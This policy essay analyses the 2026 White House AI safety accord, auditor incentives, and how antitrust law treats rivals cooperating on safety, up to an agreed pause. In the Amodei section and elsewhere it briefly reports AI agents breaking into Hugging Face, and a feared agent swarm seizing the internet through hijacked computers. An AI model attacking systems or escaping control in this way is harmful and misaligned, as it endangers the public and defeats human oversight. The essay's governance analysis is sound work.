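On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

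1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls.
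4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the SI Force, the government task force that follows up on the accord. By the end of December, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, they are to set minimum internal standards and aim to hold the directors' committee's first meeting. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

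The four layers are sensible, and the last one resembles an approach that worked in the nuclear industry. Peach Bottom changed when INPO bypassed the managers and went to the directors. Directors need to hear about problems from somebody other than the chief executive, because internal warnings can fail. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face break-in.

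The accord lacks penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings. INPO's findings are also confidential, but the NRC and the insurer can act on them, and an operator can't replace INPO with a more lenient inspector.

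An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit earns the auditor $5 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. A harsh report would then cost the auditor an average of $2 million in the first year alone. That cost would disappear if an outside body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund. The planned authority's power to certify auditors would help keep out incompetent ones, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to be lenient unless the authority also decided who audits whom.

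| What seemed to matter | Planned standards authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect members | **Probably.** It would set rules for outside tests and certify auditors | **Partly.** Each company hires an auditor, apparently of its own choice |
| Poor results have consequences | **Undecided** | **Weak.** The results go to the company's own directors |
| A regulator stands behind it | **No**, though the original proposal included one | **Partly.** A government task force sets dates with the companies but has no penalties under the accord |
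| Every important developer belongs | **No.** Three founders so far | **No.** Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed |
| Members share a fate | **Partly** | **Partly** |

On the evidence so far, both arrangements are closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, although the accord does provide for outside auditors from the beginning. The task force could also become more like a regulator. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that one of its two leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports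 that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Even then, Gan's model suggests that audits would do little to slow a race unless the rules also limited speed.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. Nuclear operators had nothing to gain from a rival's accident, but an AI company might. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to new rules that cost each rival $2 billion, but also sends each rival customers worth $3 billion. The rivals come out ahead, so they have no financial reason to spend money on preventing it. They would willingly police one another only if, like the nuclear operators, they expected an accident to stop the whole industry. The Hugging Face break-in did put some shared pressure on all six companies, since it helped to prompt their September meeting at the White House, but none of them had to stop selling its models.

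### Whether incumbents would write rules against their rivals

Critics of the standards authority also worry that, if it had real power, its founders would decide which models count as frontier models and what standards those models must meet. Some people in the industry fear this would make it harder for competitors, especially open-weight developers, to enter the market.

Cost is one way this could happen. A $5 million assessment would take 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. The rules could also favour one way of doing business. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is possible for a company that sells access but not for one that publishes weights. Such a rule would have a good safety rationale, but it would also protect the business of the three companies writing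 it, and the safety rationale would make their self-interest harder to challenge.

For now the danger is limited, because the authority would leave most open-weight developers alone. The danger would grow if passing the assessment became a condition of selling in the United States, as Hassabis proposed. FINRA has some protection against this sort of abuse. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board, and the SEC asks for public comments on FINRA's proposed rules before approving them. The authority could set up its board the same way without the government's help.

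Meta's position is awkward for both sides of the argument. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the standards body. Meta's objection may be fair, since it would have to follow rules written by three competitors. But Zuckerberg also opposed the executive order, and so helped to block the version in which a government could have restrained those competitors.

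Supporters of self-regulation reply that the government has not acted and that the companies can't wait for it. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to new federal legislation. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies in November, while a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum. If these proposals became law, self-regulation would have something like the NRC behind it. Until then, fear of such laws may encourage companies to behave, but only while they think the laws are likely.

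Supporters also argue that only the companies understand their models. Trump said something similar after the meeting, telling reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". Much of the expertise is inside the companies, as it was in the nuclear industry, and INPO used it well by borrowing staff from one plant to inspect another. But METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have shown that outsiders can assess frontier models when a company gives them enough access. The NRC also employed its own engineers, and never had to rely on INPO's judgment alone when deciding whether a reactor could run.

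## What competition law lets rivals share and agree

Unlike the nuclear operators of the 1980s, AI companies compete for the same customers, and agreements between competitors can break competition law (called antitrust law in the US). The law protects customers from companies that agree to charge more or improve their products less. But an agreement to delay the next model looks much the same whether the companies are afraid of the model or want to compete less.

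The penalties make companies cautious even about cooperation that is probably legal. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a company can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose a joint safety project would save a company $20 million, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion in customer losses. Because damages are tripled, the expected cost is $30 million, so the company stays out of the project.

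In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court warned that business people might avoid useful conduct close to the legal line for fear of prosecution. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the passage.

### How courts judge an agreement

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two tests American courts mainly use to judge agreements between rivals. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

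Courts can give little weight to safety when they judge an agreement between rivals. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap designs and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, because the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

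AI companies could still argue that a joint test gives customers a better product, since that is a claim about competition. They would find it much harder to justify reducing competition on the grounds that it protects bystanders. Preventing harm to bystanders is one of the best reasons for AI companies to cooperate, but antitrust courts are poorly placed to weigh it.

Companies can also break competition law by exchanging information. If one company privately tells a rival that its next model won't be ready before March, the rival can delay a price cut until then, even if neither has promised anything. Current prices, costs, product plans and release dates are therefore the riskiest things to discuss.

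Some ways of slowing down involve no agreement. A company may pause on its own, or slow down after seeing a rival do so, as companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Rivals may also jointly ask the government to impose a limit. The Supreme Court protected that kind of lobbying in 1961, in a case about railways' campaign for laws against truckers.

European Union law similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development, but exempts them if they bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, which all three were able to do. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation,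 such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

### From threat reports to an agreed pause

The table ranks six kinds of cooperation from legally safest to riskiest. The ranking relies on cases from other industries, and an agreement's details could move it up or down the list.

| Cooperation | What passes between rivals | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Technical details of attacks and flaws | Low risk |
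| Joint safety research | Findings, staff, computing power | Rule of reason, with reduced damages if the companies register the project |
| Common tests | Test methods and results | Usually lawful; riskier for unreleased models |
| Common minimum standards | A promise to do at least so much | Usually lawful if the process is fair and members may do more |
| Agreed release dates | A promise not to sell before a certain day | High risk |
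| An agreed pause | A promise to stop developing | Highest risk; a court might condemn it outright |

Sharing threat data raises few competition concerns because it reveals little about companies' prices or plans. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". Congress explicitly exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might fit the exemption's wording, but considers this too uncertain to rely on. Warnings about dangerous new capabilities are legally more sensitive than lists of jailbreaks because the warnings also reveal a developer's progress.

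The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. In the example above, the expected cost of a lawsuit would fall from $30 million to $10 million, and the company would join the project. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a slowdown.

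Shared tests become legally risky when competitors can use them to shut someone out. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue the American Gas Association, which had refused to approve its product. The company said the tests were arbitrary, its competitors had influenced them, and utilities wouldn't supply gas to unapproved burners. Testing each other's unreleased models raises another problem, because each company learns what the other is about to sell. Felstead suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

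Companies can misuse a standards body to harm a competitor, as happened at ASME, whose boiler code became law across most of the United States. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device like a new competitor's met the code. The chairman of the relevant committee, who had also helped with the letter, drafted a reply that made the competitor's device look unsafe, and the leading maker's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable. The planned AI standards authority could face similar claims if its three founders wrote rules that their rivals couldn't meet.

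A standard also carries more legal risk when it stops companies from exceeding it. The German carmakers would have had a much better case if each had remained free to clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the others.

The US government has challenged an agreement on release dates before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new equipment only on a common date. The carmakers had presented their arrangement, which included sharing patents, as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether the arrangement was legal.

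A pause goes further because it stops the development of a product as well as its sale. Felstead describes a scheme in which a company would tell its rivals when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop until they had dealt with the risk. This might be the most useful form of cooperation, he writes, but a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act. Even OpenAI's charter could be a problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first and to start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

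A pause tied to a specific danger, with a fixed end, might still be easier to defend in court than a permanent timetable for releases. But the general pattern is a problem for safety, because the cooperation at the top of the table, which is the easiest to defend legally, does little to slow a race if Gan's model is right. Limits on speed, at the bottom, would slow it the most but are the hardest to defend.

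### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for the riskiest kind of cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

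He uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while taking enough time to make them safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they are. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps:

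1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, so it raises few antitrust problems. The second combines standards, which are fairly safe under antitrust law, with riskier limits on speed. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

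OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Two days later, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed to the same speed.

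### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Congress already had a bill on the subject. On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced what news reports described as a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is considerably broader. It would let companies do two things:

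- exchange information or assistance, including staff, data and hardware, to deal with a listed security risk;
- agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI in order to reduce such a risk, if they first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

The listed risks include theft or distillation by China and certain other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. The exemption could therefore cover most of what Amodei wants from companies, including an agreed pause. Senator Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), confirms that it covers delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models.

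A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of its action had any other purpose. That could be hard to show. Suppose three companies together sell $5 billion of AI services a month, and their next models would force prices down by 10%. Delaying those models for three months would earn them an extra $1.5 billion even if the models were harmless, so their willingness to wait wouldn't prove that they were worried about safety.

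The companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if their coordination was likely to increase the overall risk, or if they couldn't prove their purpose. The bill also says it doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but that sentence refers only to information-sharing. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, says all three stay illegal and doesn't mention this limit. The purpose test should catch most abuses of an agreed delay, but repeating the ban for delays would be safer.

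The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Its sponsors also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured an exemption in that bill earlier in the year. In mid-September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff bill had been added to the defence bill, but Bloomberg thought any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

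### Whether companies need an exemption

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests. They are probably right about the top half of the table. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged threat information since 2025 without a special exemption. But Lehane was defending safety work in general, and his answer doesn't show that an agreed slowdown would be legal. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

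For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that companies request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan.

Guidance would be most useful for the cases in the middle of the table, such as two companies testing each other's unreleased models. It is quicker than legislation and easier to correct, but agencies can also withdraw it easily, as they did in December 2024 with their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A review letter also does not stop customers from suing. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, given the ruling against the engineers.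 Guidance might therefore offer little protection to companies that agree to a pause.

Legislation is therefore the more dependable way to make an agreed pause lawful. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, defend the Banks–Schiff bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill, as did Google and several AI safety groups. Felstead suggests a narrower change, which would amend the joint-research law to permit temporary output limits that respond to a specific danger and are subject to review.

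State governments may also be able to authorise companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1943 when it upheld a California programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market, because the state itself had adopted and enforced it. Later rulings require the state to actively supervise any private companies involved, so California would need officials who could judge whether a pause in AI development was justified and reject one that wasn't.

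Opponents think an exemption would shelter a cartel. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". This objection is weak against sharing jailbreaks but strong against agreeing release dates, because the companies would profit from the delay whatever their motives. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

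A government could avoid much of this dispute by setting the same limit on the pace of development for every company, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. A letter from a coalition that includes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Government rules answer the cartel objection better than an exemption does, but they require a government willing to act.

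### Telling safety cooperation from collusion

If Congress allows companies to agree on a slowdown, it could copy the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. A federal official has to chair the meetings, somebody must keep a full transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

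The Banks–Schiff bill has fewer protections.

| Safeguard | How it helps | In the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A government official attends meetings | Companies find it harder to drift into talk of prices and launch plans | No, only advance notice of a delay |
| Published minutes | Customers and excluded rivals can see what the companies agreed | No, the notices are secret |
| Open membership | Founders can't use the group to shut out competitors | No requirement |
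| An expiry date | Companies have to justify the restriction again | No |
| Limits on using shared information | Threat reports don't become product research | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the companies | Nobody has to disprove a claim of safety | Yes |

The missing expiry date is surprising because Schiff's office says the bill follows the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Congress passed for ten years. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries were asking in November for the 2015 law's protections to continue through 2035. Having to seek renewal is inconvenient for them, but it lets Congress check whether the exemption is still worth having.

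Some of these safeguards need limits. A group could publish its decisions at once but withhold details of unfixed flaws until later. Open membership can be abused. In the 1980s a maker of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company could be sued for this. An AI group could therefore admit any developer that met published security conditions, but let independent members set its standards.

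Companies that agreed to a pause would also need to state the danger that triggered it and the test that would end it, and let an outside evaluator judge whether a model had passed. Otherwise they could extend the pause as long as it was profitable. A US exemption would apply only to US law, and the companies also sell their models in Europe, so they would have to satisfy the European Commission separately.
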